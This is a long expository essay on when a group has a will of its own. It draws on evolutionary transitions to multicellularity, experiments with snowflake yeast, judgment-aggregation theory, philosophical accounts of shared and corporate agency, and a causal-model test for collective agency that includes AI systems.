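Many animals start roughly this way, from one fertilised egg. West and colleagues found that cells have become permanently multicellular only in lineages where daughter cells stay attached after division. Slime moulds, which form bodies when separate cells crawl together, have never become permanently multicellular and are so only part of the time.

Insects can't rely on identical genes, but monogamy achieves something similar. In Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when

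r_h B − r_o C > 0

Here B is the number of extra young that the helper's work allows someone else to raise, C is the number of its own young it forgoes, and r_h and r_o are its relatedness to those extra young and to its own. In most animals, a daughter whose parents mate only with each other is related by one half to both her siblings and her own young. Raising a sibling therefore spreads her genes as much as raising one of her own young, so selection favours whichever course produces more young.

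If her mother mates equally with two males, her average relatedness to her siblings falls to 3/8, and selection favors helping only when B exceeds 4/3 of C. A rich enough food supply could still meet that condition, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because a sister's young and her own would no longer be worth the same to her. This is why West and colleagues doubt that ecological benefits alone can make up for low relatedness. By their account, every lineage that evolved a worker caste did so under lifetime monogamy or asexual reproduction.

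Honeybee queens mate with many males, an apparent counterexample, but West and colleagues argue that this evolved later and helped to stop workers from reproducing. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to her brothers (0.25). Under monogamy she is also more closely related to her full sisters' sons (0.375) than to her brothers, so she has no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. When the queen mates with many males, most other workers are half-sisters, whose sons are related to her by only 0.125. Workers then benefit from eating one another's eggs, and they do this so effectively that a worker gains little by laying her own.

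No official directs this policing. It falls to whichever workers find an egg, and it suppresses rivalry as effectively as a controller might.

### Snowflake yeast

The early transitions took place at least hundreds of millions of years ago, so biologists mostly have to infer how they happened. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, tried to start one in the laboratory. They grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom 100 microlitres to 10 millilitres of fresh food. After a week they replaced the wait with ten seconds in a gentle centrifuge. Clumps survived because they sink faster than single cells.

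After 60 transfers, branching clusters that looked like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They were 34 per cent fitter than single cells under this regime, but seemed to be about 10 per cent less fit without it. The clusters grew because new cells failed to separate from their mothers. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, losing one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to cause this. Each branch that breaks off traces back to a single cell, so the cluster's shape alone keeps nearly all its cells genetically identical, which protects it against cheats.

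The clusters then began to evolve traits of their own. Ratcliff and colleagues took yeast that already formed snowflakes and gave it 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle at each of 35 more transfers. With only 5 minutes to settle, clusters more than doubled the size at which they reproduced. In the original populations, programmed cell death also became more common. Branches break off more easily at dead cells, so a large cluster can release more offspring, each of them smaller. Among offspring with any dead cells, the cell at the breaking point was dead 76 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent expected by chance. The cells that died this way, fewer than about 2 per cent of the total, left no descendants, but their deaths increased the number of offspring the cluster produced.

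Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, ran the selection for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations, in 15 populations. In the five that grew without oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. Branches in these large clusters had become so entangled that a cluster held together even after many bonds between cells broke. In the ten populations that used oxygen, the clusters stayed microscopic.

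Another experiment bears more directly on whether the group had become the individual. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, compared 20 populations of snowflake yeast with 20 of "floc" yeast, whose separate cells stick together in mixed clumps. For 24 weeks they selected both kinds for fast growth and fast settling, then had the evolved yeast compete against its ancestors.

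| | Gain while growing | Gain while settling |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake yeast | 5.5% | 28% |
| Floc yeast | 24% | 3%, not statistically significant |

Floc yeast evolved to settle twelve times faster when alone, but this gave it almost no advantage in competition with its ancestor, because its clumps picked up ancestral cells and carried them down too. Selection acted mainly on groups in the snowflake yeast and mainly on cells in the floc yeast. Comparisons between living species had long suggested that descent from one cell matters, but species differ in many other ways, whereas these strains started out almost identical.

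Clonal groups can still have free riders, however. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes them in another yeast, where single cells attach themselves to snowflakes, sink with them and grow faster than they do. The transition is also incomplete. When Ratcliff and colleagues separated a cluster with enzymes, each cell could grow into a new cluster, so the cells do not strictly depend on the group to reproduce. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) took yeast from day 1,000 of the long experiment and grew it for 70 days on a solid surface that favours small groups. Most of the populations evolved smaller clusters.

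### Why human groups stay half-integrated

Heylighen and Campbell applied similar reasoning to people. They compared rivalry to a forest, where each tree has to keep growing taller because its neighbours would otherwise shade it. The trees end up with about as much light as before, but they have used resources to grow their trunks.

Insects with sterile castes avoid rivalry among cooperators, but people go on having their own children, so their rivalry never ends. Heylighen and Campbell thought culture partly makes up for this. If learners tend to adopt whatever most people around them believe, each group becomes more uniform and groups become more different from one another. Selection between groups is strongest under these conditions, and groups with beliefs that encourage cooperation can then replace the others. However, solidarity inside a group usually comes with hostility towards outsiders.

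Shared belief isn't enough in a large society, so other means of control have to support it. People in small groups watch one another, but this stops working when they no longer meet face to face. Religion can make people restrain themselves when nobody is looking, until rival beliefs weaken it. Laws cover everybody, but no state can watch every citizen. Markets restrain greed without anyone in charge, though they are prone to booms and crashes and need laws to enforce contracts. A person may also face conflicting pressures from religion, the law, the market and friends.

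The same trouble appears inside organisations, where people who work in one room often become loyal to each other against customers, other departments and head office, and cover up each other's mistakes. Leaders have more opportunity than anyone else to exploit the group. Heylighen and Campbell cite experiments in which five people, each holding a few cards, had to assemble the best poker hand. Groups that passed all their messages through one person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. A coordinator is so useful that a group can be better off with one even if that person takes far more than a fair share.

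They concluded that humans are "profoundly ambivalent" social animals. They disagreed with both Turchin, who saw society as a superorganism, and the control theorist William Powers, who held that there is no control above the level of the individual.

Their argument explains well why a nation is less integrated than a beehive, but it doesn't show that a nation is less capable of having a will. The rivalry they describe is ultimately over descendants, and people with rival families and careers can still agree on a budget and carry it out. Biologists have good reason to care who reproduces, since that determines which groups evolve adaptations, but finding out who sets a group's goals requires a different test.

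### How far a system's goals reach

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Michael Levin defined a self by the goals it can pursue and measured its size by how far those goals extend in space and time. He called this reach a cognitive light cone. A bacterium follows the concentration of sugar around it and remembers the last few moments. A dog can care about its yard this afternoon but not about a town ten miles away next month. People work for things that will happen on other continents after they die.

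Levin sees a body as a larger self made from smaller ones. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg and then stop. No single cell could represent a leg, so he attributes the goal of rebuilding it to the tissue. Levin thinks cells join their goals partly through gap junctions, channels that let ions and molecules pass directly from one cell to the next. A chemical signal from outside carries information about a neighbour, whereas a change that spreads through a gap junction becomes part of the cell's own state. The cells therefore in effect share a memory, and it is hard for one to gain at another's expense.

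Levin's group tested this on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. They cut out pieces and briefly treated them with octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Some pieces grew a head at both ends. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, although nobody had changed their genes. In a 2017 study by Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues, most treated pieces grew into normal-looking worms, but about a quarter of those produced two-headed worms when cut again. Levin took this to mean that the tissue stores a target shape that an experimenter can rewrite.

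He explained cancer as the reverse process. A cell that loses its electrical connection to its neighbours goes back to pursuing goals on the scale of a single cell, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. On this account a cancer cell has a smaller self than other cells but is no more selfish. In 2011 his group altered the voltage of certain cells in tadpoles, and pigment cells elsewhere began to multiply and invade other tissues without any cancer-causing mutation. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin put cancer genes into tadpoles and found that restoring the cells' normal voltage reduced the number of tumour-like growths.

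These experiments show that electrical signals between cells help control the shape of a body. Critics object that calling the result a goal adds nothing. Biologists can also make two-headed planarians by switching off a gene in a chemical pathway that determines whether tissue becomes head or tail. If octanol affects that pathway in the same way, a lasting chemical state would explain the two heads without any stored target. The tumour experiments have chemical explanations too, and the usual account of cancer already describes cells that escape selection at the level of the body and compete as individuals.

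Levin replied that talk of goals is justified only if experiments show that it helps researchers predict or change a system more easily than they could by following its molecules. Regeneration partly meets this reasonable standard, because tissue that reaches the same shape from many different starting points is compensating for disturbances in something like Joslyn's active sense. The cancer evidence is weaker, because it shows that voltage matters but not that a tumour cell's goals have shrunk.

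### A yeast cluster and a firm

A system can meet either criterion without meeting the other. Snowflake yeast is well on the way to being an individual in the evolutionary sense, since selection acts mainly on clusters. But nothing suggests that a cluster has goals. It reproduces when crowding inside it snaps a branch, and even the largest clusters don't steer food to their inner cells. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that the cells' metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid, which creates currents that carry nutrients in. Single cells respond to starvation by changing how they grow, so the members show more goal-directed behaviour than the whole.

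A mining company is the opposite case. Its employees can resign, and none of them needs it in order to have children, so by the evolutionary tests it isn't an individual. Yet its goals reach further than those of many of its employees. It can spend fifteen years opening a mine on another continent, change the plan when the price of copper falls, and finish with an entirely different staff.

However, Levin's measure doesn't determine whose goals it measures. A company whose founder makes every decision may have the same mine, schedule and budget as one whose board decides by vote, and so the same light cone. The first may have only the founder's will. Whether the second has a will of its own depends on how its members' opinions become its decisions.

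## The philosophical view: groups that reason and commit themselves

A company's board can adopt a policy that none of its directors supports, even if they all vote honestly. Some philosophers consider this the best evidence that groups can have minds. They argue that a group that has to stay consistent over many decisions must sometimes overrule its members, and that a group that does so reliably is an agent in its own right.

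The argument needs a definition of an agent that doesn't assume a brain. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions. An agent has beliefs, or something that represents how things are. It has goals, or something that represents how it would like things to be. And it can act on the two together, as someone does who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it. An agent can't plan on contradictory beliefs, so its beliefs must also be reasonably consistent, which is surprisingly hard for groups to achieve.

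### Three judges and two questions

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the difficulty in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use one of their examples, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if a valid contract existed (p) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (q), but not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

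| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. It holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This happens because one pair of judges accepts p and a different pair accepts q, and only the first judge accepts both.

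List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group of three or more that reasons together. Such a group has to choose between following its members' views on every question and ensuring that its own views are consistent. It may manage both by luck, but it can't count on that.

The questions can come up months apart. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for the rest, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Different majorities vote against higher taxes, for more defence spending and for more spending on everything else, although each member's own budget is consistent.

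Pettit thinks the party can't accept this result, because its supporters and the voters would laugh at it. But if opinion polls find that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending, nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word, since it never promised to be consistent.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so if it meets some fairly modest conditions. They considered a group of at least two people who must judge p, q, "p and q" and "not both p and q". They assumed that each member is rational in three ways. The member accepts either a proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts any other proposition under discussion that logically follows (deductive closure). The group's judgements have to be rational in the same ways, and the rule that produces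 them has to satisfy three more conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational judgements that the members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgements, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, so if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

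No rule satisfies all of this. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining preferences.

The three judges show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, a group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q", so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "p and q" while rejecting p, which is also a contradiction. This reasoning doesn't depend on majority rule, so requiring a two-thirds vote or unanimity wouldn't help. For every group of two or more, some set of votes causes a similar problem.

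Real groups avoid the theorem's result by giving up at least one of its conditions, and some of their methods leave little room for a collective will. A group that lets one person decide everything will be consistent but, like Rousseau's master and his slaves, it will have only that person's will. Another group may happen to have an odd number of members who can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. Majority voting will then give consistent results, but the group's views will be exactly those of the person in the middle. A third group might act only on what everyone accepts, but List and Pettit expect such a group to get very little done.

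### A decision that nobody supports

The most promising method is to vote only on the basic questions and derive the rest by logic. Under this premise-based procedure, the three judges vote on p and on q, accept both, and find the defendant liable. The court's judgments are consistent again, but two of its three judges think the verdict is wrong. The procedure gives up systematicity because it counts votes on p and q but ignores what the judges think about "p and q".

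Sometimes every member disagrees with the result. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can all bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
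|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair takes a vote on each of the first three questions, all three pass and the company gives up the pay rise. The chair can announce this as the company's intention, although no worker intends it at that moment. The workers will come to intend it afterwards, because the company can act only through them, but their intentions will result from the company's. Pettit concludes that the company's intention isn't made up of the workers' intentions.

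The example is a problem for the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talk of a group's beliefs is just an indirect way of describing what all or most of its members believe. Pettit's answer to him requires only weak emergence, meaning that if we copied the workers, their opinions and their acceptance of the procedure, we would also copy the company's intention.

Pettit bases his case for group minds on what a group does over months and years. A surprising result alone wouldn't be enough, since a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure to the same votes. The group keeps to its decisions, draws conclusions from them, revises its judgements when the evidence changes and acts on the outcome. Pettit sees no good reason to deny that something which does all this has beliefs and intentions. One objection is that the group is made of the wrong material, but brain cells aren't inherently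 mental either. Another is that something outside the group controls it, to which Pettit replies that the group forms its judgements internally.

That last reply doesn't work for every group. In many of List and Pettit's own examples, an outside authority has told a committee which grounds to decide on. A promotions committee may reason without error from criteria the university set, but like a thermostat, it serves a goal that somebody else chose. The workers' company has a better claim to a will of its own, because its members can also decide what the company is for.

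Someone also has to choose the premises. List and Pettit acknowledge that no questions are inherently basic, and that one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. The workers could have voted on the pay rise first and inferred that one of their three premises was false. If a chair who wants the guard picks the procedure after finding out how everyone will vote, the chair effectively makes the decision. The case for a group mind is much stronger when a group settles its procedure in advance and sticks to it even when the results are unwelcome.

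Pettit goes further and calls such groups persons. A dog can be consistent, but unlike a political party, it can't say what it believes and let others hold it to that. He concedes that groups are persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no senses or memories of their own, and they form views only on matters connected with their purpose. His argument therefore supports the idea that groups have a will based on reasoning, but not that they feel anything when they exercise it.

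### The decision structure of a company

In most companies, few staff vote on anything. Pettit allows for this by saying that members can endorse a procedure just by not using their power to leave or object. Peter French's 1979 account of companies doesn't depend on votes at all. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. The structure consists of an organisation chart and rules for making corporate decisions, and it turns the intentions and acts of many people into a decision of the corporation.

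The structure also helps separate what a company does from what its employees do. If a purchasing manager orders steel because the board's plan requires it, the company has ordered steel. But if she orders steel for her brother's boat and hides the invoice, the act is hers alone, even though the two orders may look the same to the steelworks.

Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a corporation only carries out and shapes what they intend. This fits the purchasing manager better than the three workers. Every step of their company's plan will be some worker's action, but none of them originated the plan. Velasquez later added that only individuals have real intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and that we can at most treat a corporation as if it had intentions. That is a strong objection to the idea that a company has a felt will, but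 it is much less clear why a company would need consciousness to reason from its policies to a decision.

### Agents smaller and larger than a person

These accounts all assume that each human being is one agent. Carol Rovane (1997) rejected that assumption and concluded that many human beings could together make up one person, and that one human being could contain several. For her, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which is a commitment to consider a whole body of beliefs and values together, work out what they imply would be best to do, and do it.

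*Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (Rovane, 2017) argues that nobody is born with this commitment. A newborn is moved only by the desires of the moment, and unity comes later, through effort, because some project requires it. A career, for example, requires a person to coordinate thoughts and actions over decades. Other projects require unity within only part of a life, or across several people's lives, and the boundary of the agent then follows the boundary of the project.

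Her main example is a philosophy department that wants a sensible set of requirements for its doctoral students. If the professors just voted, and a student asked why a course was compulsory, they could only say that the vote had gone that way. Instead, they pool every relevant consideration any of them has thought of and work out what follows from them all. The department can then explain the requirement to the student, with reasoning that may not match that of any one professor.

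Rovane doesn't require the department to keep its commitments every time. A commitment differs from a mere tendency because an agent can fail to live up to it and still have it, provided the agent treats the failure as a reason for self-criticism. On this account, a department that discovers two contradictory rules is still an agent if it treats the contradiction as a failure, but may not be if it is indifferent.

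The professors' thoughts about the curriculum belong to the department's point of view, while their thoughts about their marriages and their own research belong to other agents, each of which is, as Rovane puts it, somewhat smaller than human size. She thinks people usually divide in this way when they form a group agent. Rousseau's general will is the exception, if it is possible at all, because his political community exists only to serve its citizens' ends and so gives them no reason to divide themselves.

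Pettit disagrees and holds that the human being always has priority. People choose which groups to join and leave, and whether to put a group's goals before their own. He also finds it hard to imagine how a human being and a committee could settle a conflict inside one head. A professor could hardly toss a coin against the department, for example, as two people who can't agree might do.

Rovane's account makes good sense of people who sincerely say that they are speaking "as chair", but it has more trouble with resignations. A professor deciding whether to leave may weigh the department's needs against a sick parent and an unfinished book, and all of these considerations seem to belong to a single point of view. If they do, the professor was a single agent all along, or at least became one while deciding.

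### Plans and promises between members

Other philosophers start from the members and ask what it takes for them to act together. Michael Bratman argues that their plans have to interlock. In Pettit's summary of his account, you and I share an intention to do something if each of us intends that we do it, each of us intends this partly because the other does, and we both know this about each other. Our more detailed plans also have to fit together. If you intend to paint our house red all over and I intend to paint it blue all over, our plans conflict, even though we both intend to paint it.

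*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* aims to explain small-scale shared activities, such as having a conversation or building a boat together, without appealing to a group mind, using only the ideas we already need to understand how one person plans.

 It needs no special kind of intention and no agent at the level of the group.

Margaret Gilbert also starts from the members, but she argues that acting together takes more than their separate plans. In her account, people who act together make a joint commitment, which binds them all and which no one may rescind alone. By making it, they form what she calls a plural subject. If two people are out for a walk together and one turns off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint, because it takes both of them to end the commitment.

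Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts differ when people change their minds in private. Suppose two friends agree to climb to the top of a hill, and each then secretly decides to turn back partway. For Bratman, they no longer share an intention to reach the top, since neither of them intends it. For Gilbert, they are still committed to reaching it until they release each other. On Gilbert's account, the pair therefore comes closer to having a will that differs from the will of each member, but their commitment won't get them to the top if neither means to keep it.

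Pettit objects that accounts of this kind leave out consistency. The three judges could share an intention to decide the case, know that they share it, and still reach contradictory collective judgments by voting on each question separately. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show that Bratman or Gilbert is wrong about what acting together requires. List accepts that strikers, or villagers who cooperate on a public project, can act jointly and even share intentions without becoming a group agent.

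Some early work on systems of many software agents conflated the two ideas. Panzarasa and Jennings, in *The Organisation of Sociality*, extended agency from individuals to whole systems by combining the members' mental states into mutual beliefs, joint intentions and joint commitments. By Pettit's standard, such a system would have shared attitudes, but they might not be consistent.

### A committee, a market and a crowd

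Each account has its own mark of membership, and so finds members in different places.

| Account | What makes someone a member | Committee | Market | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Taking part in the group's procedure, or accepting it when free to leave or object | An agent, if it keeps its judgements consistent | No agent | No agent |
| French | Having a place in the decision structure | An agent, if its rules produce decisions of its own | No agent | No agent |
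| Rovane | Having thoughts that belong to the group's deliberation | An agent, if it pools its members' reasons | No agent | No agent |
| Gilbert | Being party to a joint commitment | A plural subject | No plural subject | A plural subject only if the people in it commit themselves together |
| Bratman | Intending that the group act, partly because the others do | Shared intention | No shared intention | Shared intention in some cases |

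If the three judges vote on every question separately, they aren't reliably consistent enough to count as an agent by List and Pettit's standard. The same judges, with the same opinions, may become an agent if they adopt the premise-based procedure and keep to it. This boundary is quite different from the one biologists draw, because the new procedure doesn't change how the judges reproduce or depend on one another.

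The market fails every test. Traders can end a shortage without any of them intending that they do so together, and no procedure turns their opinions into a judgement that the market could later contradict. A sale may commit a buyer and a seller to each other, but it doesn't commit either of them to the market price. The company that runs a stock exchange is different because it has a board and policies.

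Crowds are more varied. People who shout at a referee because everyone around them is shouting may have no intention that they shout together. When people sing an anthem, though, they often intend to sing together and can hear others joining in. They may well share an intention in Bratman's sense, although his account is about small groups and applies less clearly to a stadium. On List and Pettit's account, the crowd is still not a group agent, because it has no body of judgements to keep consistent. It might start to acquire one if it chose spokespeople, drew up demands and stuck to them over time.

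### Companies, AI systems and responsibility

List argues that group agents are already a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people and procedures instead of electronics. Both companies and AI systems can meet his three conditions for agency without being human. They differ in how they depend on people. A company consists of its members, so its attitudes are determined by their attitudes and how they are organised. The designers of an AI system only cause it to exist, and it may keep running without them.

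The comparison matters most when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore what seemed like adequate legal responsibility. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and thinks AI systems could produce similar gaps even when their designers and operators have been careful.

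Blaming the company or the machine to fill the gap is justified only if it is fit to be held responsible. Nobody blames a hurricane, however much damage it does. List requires that an agent can judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs to make them, and has control over what it does. A company with a working ethics committee might meet these conditions. Its members would also remain responsible, to the extent that they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses the same reasoning to support civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

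List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives can bear responsibility for the systems' actions. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. David Storrs-Fox opened the University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* with a talk on whether a group agent made up of people and AI systems could be blameworthy.

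Something can also be a legal agent without being a moral one. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Companies are uncontroversially legal agents, since they own property, sign contracts and go to court, but philosophers still dispute whether they are moral agents. Whether a single AI system can be either kind of agent is controversial, and Fourie thinks that no existing system is likely to be a moral agent. He suggests that the law might still treat some systems as able to create rights and duties by their own actions, while their developers remain responsible too. A group made up only of AI agents would be collective and non-human, though Fourie's examples of that kind are companies and states.

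Legal status is poor evidence of a will, because some legal systems give it to natural features, and a company can have it however it makes its decisions. List thinks the law can give companies and AI systems rights because this is useful to people, without supposing that the companies or AI systems matter for their own sake.

His argument that group agents are real comes from social science instead. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and students of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as we have for believing in electromagnetic fields. We would lose this reason if someone could explain the firm equally well from its managers' incentives.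 List treats success in explaining a group this way only as evidence that it meets his three conditions, whereas followers of Daniel Dennett think such success is most of what being an agent means.

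## The predictive view: a group has a will if treating it as one agent predicts what it does

On the predictive view, a group has goals of its own if people can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a single agent. Having a controller, a shared reproductive fate or a consistent set of judgements matters only to the extent that it makes the group predictable. Daniel Dennett developed the idea to explain what it is for anyone to believe or want something. Others applied it to companies and states, and in 2026 three researchers turned it into a mathematical test.

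### Lecterns, chess players and Martians

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires.

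The predictive view could count everything as an agent. Dennett pointed out that the lectern in his lecture room behaved just like a rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He excluded it because treating it as an agent told him nothing new, since he already knew that it would stay put. Treating a chess player as an agent does improve prediction, because it reduces a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

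Dennett argued that even someone who could predict everything from physics could miss something without the stance. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street this way, including how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he dialled to order 500 shares of General Motors. If they didn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern. Dennett held that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

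This also answers the objection that we could predict a company just as well from its staff. Someone who could predict every employee perfectly might still fail to notice that, if the purchasing manager were ill on the day the company needed steel, a deputy or a computer program would place much the same order.

### From people to companies

Tollefsen (2002) argued in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and goals. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), she defended the principle that something is an agent if and only if we can interpret it. On this view, an agent must have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it can be responsible, and she argued that organisations have one.

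She later expanded this into a book, *Groups as Agents* (2015). She thought we should start from how people make sense of one another, which they do without knowing anything about each other's inner workings. We can make sense of Ford's response to a rise in petrol prices in the same way, without following what individual managers do.

In a review of the book, Katherine Ritchie (2016) asked who should do the interpreting. Ordinary people make mistakes and disagree, but we expect a single answer to whether Ford believes it should cut its prices. In *Two theories of group agency*, Strohmaier (2019) therefore stated the view in terms of an ideal interpreter, who knows everything about a group's outward behaviour and can process it all. On this version, a group has a belief or goal if and only if the ideal interpreter would successfully predict the group's behaviour by ascribing that belief or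 goal to it.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit was interested in systems where the stance is useful at two levels at once, such as a corporation and its departments. He said he had no satisfactory account of what makes a real "superagent" rather than "just a bunch of agents hanging out together", and used Dennett's test in the meantime. He wanted a mathematical theory that would do for such systems what game theory did for conflict and cooperation.

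Kulveit set three requirements for the theory. It should represent agents at every level by the same kind of mathematical object, so a model in which agents vote and produce a "contract" would not qualify. It should be rich enough to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency to its members' detriment. And it should represent goals and beliefs as well as actions. He hoped the theory could eventually express what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

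### A model that survives interference

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied part of such a theory in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They worried that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Their basic idea is that a good description of a group as one agent should still yield correct predictions when someone interferes with the group or its surroundings.

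The analysis starts with a causal game, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables are decisions, chance events, and utilities, which are numbers that measure how well things turn out for an agent. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism for a harvest might be the way crops respond to rain. An experimenter can change one mechanism and see whether the others change.

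An agent responds rationally to a utility if, whatever the other mechanisms are, its policy is one that some standard of rationality allows. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best-response standard, on which the agent's policy s has to satisfy

s ∈ argmax E[U | s, c]

Here U is the utility, c stands for all the other mechanisms, and the formula means that no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that setting. The requirement covers every possible c because behaviour in a single setting proves little. A man who carries an umbrella every day looks rational in a wet month, but to find out whether he carries it to stay dry, we have to see what he does when the weather changes.

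Under this definition, anything that responds rationally to some utility is an agent relative to that utility. The definition has the same problem that Dennett illustrates with a lectern. If a utility is constant, say 5 whatever happens, every policy is equally good, so whatever a thing does is a best response. A stone therefore counts as an agent that doesn't care about anything. This description is consistent with anything the stone might do, so it can't be wrong, but it also doesn't help predict what the stone will do.

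Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the stone by defining a non-trivial agent as one that acts by different rules in at least two settings. A simple thermostat fails this condition too. It switches on a heater when the room is cold, but if we connect it to a cooler instead, it follows the same rule and makes the cold room even colder.

However, the condition allows constant utilities, which make any rule a best response. Something whose rule changed from one setting to another for no good reason would therefore still pass. To exclude such cases, we also have to require a utility that makes some responses worse than others.

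The last step is to connect two models, a detailed one of the members and a high-level one of the group. This takes two translations. One of them, τ, turns facts about members into facts about the group, for example by adding up the output of a company's factories. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the members into an intervention on the group. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if

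P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

where V stands for the members' variables, V* for the group's, and y for an intervention. On the left, we intervene on the members, let them respond and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and let the high-level model predict the result. The two must agree for every intervention that ω covers, and also when nobody intervenes at all. If the high-level model contains one agent where the detailed model contains several, the several form a collective agent.

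A shared goal isn't enough to make a group predictable as one agent. Suppose two friends must choose separately between two cafés. Each gets 2 if they meet at the better café, 1 if they meet at the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. A single agent making both choices would always pick the better café. But if each friend expects the other at the worse one, going there is each one's best response, so they may end up there, which the one-agent model fails to predict. The model succeeds if each friend assumes the other will adapt to their choice, because then both pick the better café. Whether the friends form one agent can depend on how they reason about each other, even when their goal stays the same.

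### When the parts never adjust

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a result about when collective agency can't arise, which they call Proposition 16. In words, if the parts never adjust their way of acting, the whole is not an agent in any non-trivial sense. The result has three conditions:

- Each part that makes up the supposed agent keeps the same policy whatever the other mechanisms are.
- The high-level model is a strong abstraction, which means that for every intervention in it there is at least one intervention on the detailed system that produces it.
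- The translation loses no information about whatever directly influences the supposed agent's behaviour.

The proof compares any two settings of the supposed agent's surroundings in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, we can produce both by intervening on the detailed system. The parts follow the same policies in both settings, so they respond the same way to the same circumstances. The translation keeps those circumstances distinct, so the whole must also respond to them the same way. It therefore follows the same rule in every setting and cannot be a non-trivial agent, whose rule differs between some settings.

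The third condition is needed because a crude description can make a fixed rule seem to change. For example, suppose a stall opens only when it rains, but an observer records only whether each day was cloudy. If rain becomes more common on cloudy days, the observer will see the stall open on more of them and may conclude that the stall's policy has changed.

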